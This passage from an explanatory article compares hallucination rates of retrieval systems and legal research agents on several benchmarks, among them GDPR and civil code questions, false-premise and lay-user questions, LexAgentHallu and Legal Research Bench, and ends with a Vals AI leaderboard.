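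Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 questions that an outside legal expert had written, half on each law.

| Search and model | All GDPR (71) | All civil code (71) | False premise, GDPR (26) | False premise, civil code (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 9.9% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 40.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
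| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 38.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 33.8% | 30.8% | 54.8% |

The researchers conclude that the earlier patterns hold. Llama was still the weakest model overall, but the best system changed. BM25 with GPT-5, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the original civil code questions, now hallucinated in a third of its answers. GPT-4 with E5 did best on both laws.

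E5 also led to fewer flawed answers than BM25 with every model on both laws, which hadn't been true with the original questions. GPT-4 wrote those questions from the legal text and reused its vocabulary, which may have favoured BM25 because it searches for shared words. Clients rarely use a statute's vocabulary, so a developer should test the search on real client messages.

### False premises and lay users

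The original benchmark has only eight false-premise questions about the GDPR and five about the civil code, too few to rank the systems. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated on none of them, while Mixtral with BM25 hallucinated on all five about the civil code. On the expert's 57 false-premise questions, GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated on nearly a third, so its earlier perfect record was probably due to luck or easier questions.

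False premises seem to make retrieval systems less reliable, though not always. All six systems did worse on the expert's false-premise questions than on the general ones when the subject was the GDPR, and four of the six did when it was the civil code. Retrieval handles such questions poorly because a search for a rule that doesn't exist still returns ten passages. For example, one benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but the search will find passages about assessments, and a model can easily build an answer from them.

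There is also little evidence about lay users. ClaimRAG-LAW has 55 questions in the style of an ordinary citizen, 20 about the GDPR and 35 about the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that non-experts' questions are particularly challenging, and some civil code results fit this. For example, Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 80% of answers to citizens and 26% of answers to legal experts. But GPT-5 with BM25 did better for citizens than for experts on both laws, giving citizens no flawed answers about the GDPR and one about the civil code. Seven of the eight systems did better for citizens on the GDPR.

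The citizens' questions are much easier than real clients' messages. One is about the minimum age at which a child can validly consent to the processing of personal data. It is short and precise, and it has a direct answer in the law.

### Agents that search for themselves

In the systems that Das and colleagues tested, the model gets one set of passages and cannot search for more. An agent can read what it finds and search again if it notices that something is missing, which should help when the first search fails. But it also has more opportunities to make mistakes, because it has to plan its searches, use the tools properly and keep track of earlier results.

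*LexAgentHallu* has 3,414 questions and tasks on Chinese law and sorts agents' errors into seven groups, with 27 more specific types.

| Group | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Authority | Citing a law that doesn't exist |
| Legal doctrine | Leaving out an exception |
| Procedural law | Giving the wrong deadline |
| Application to the facts | Inventing a fact |
| Planning and reasoning | Reaching a conclusion too early |
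| Memory | Forgetting what the user said earlier |
| Tool use | Misreading a search result |

The first four groups cover errors about the law and the case, and the other three cover errors in how the agent works. The best of the 18 set-ups, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a framework called ReAct, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts, and the worst did so in 98.7%. The benchmark favours hard questions, so these rates are far higher than one would expect for ordinary questions.

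GPT-5.4's results suggest that an agent can get better at using its tools without making fewer legal errors. The model made working errors in 46% of its attempts in one framework and 67% in another, but legal errors in 90–91% in both. The agents also gave a wrong time limit and wrong advice about appeals or other remedies in the same attempt 2.8 times as often as expected by chance. A wrong deadline in an agent's answer is therefore a reason to doubt its advice about how to challenge a decision.

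*LexAgentHallu* doesn't compare its agents with the same models working without tools, so it can't show how many errors the tools prevented.

### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 13 models with and without tools. Practising lawyers wrote 413 questions about American law, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, 9.4 on average. An answer passes only if it contains every point and its sources are valid. Each model first worked as an agent with tools, for up to three hours per question, and then answered in one attempt without them.

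Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate with tools, 42.9%, but passed only 8.7% of the questions without them. Across the 13 models, the average drop without tools was 22.5 percentage points, and even the weakest model with tools, at 12.6%, beat the best model without them. The tools clearly help a great deal with this kind of question, though some of the difference may come from models having hours to work with tools but only one attempt without them, or from the difficulty of giving valid links from memory.

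Like an answer-level rate, the pass rate is strict, because one missing point fails the whole answer. When partial credit was given, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with tools and 63.0% without them. But about 41% of failed answers lacked at least one of the points the lawyers had weighted most heavily. In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer contained every point but failed because of its sources.

More searching didn't reliably lead to better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5% of questions. On one sample question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and its answer covered every required point, but it failed because it cited no authority.

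GPT-5.4 did the scoring. It agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of the points in a test sample, slightly more than the lawyers agreed with one another (83.4%).

Vals AI maintains an updated ranking based on 208 of the questions, which it keeps private. The table shows some of the results as of 5 November 2026.

| Model | Passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
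| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |

The top model passed 116 questions and the next three passed 115 each, a difference too small to rank them. The improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 is large, but some newer models did worse than older ones. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.5% of the questions, fewer than Claude Opus 5.

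Pass rates varied widely between areas of law, averaging 48.8% across all ranked models for health law and 15.9% for family law, which covers divorce. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in family law but passed only 10 of the 22 questions. These are questions for professional researchers, so a client might still have learned what to do next from a failed answer, but a lawyer would often have to finish the research before relying on it.
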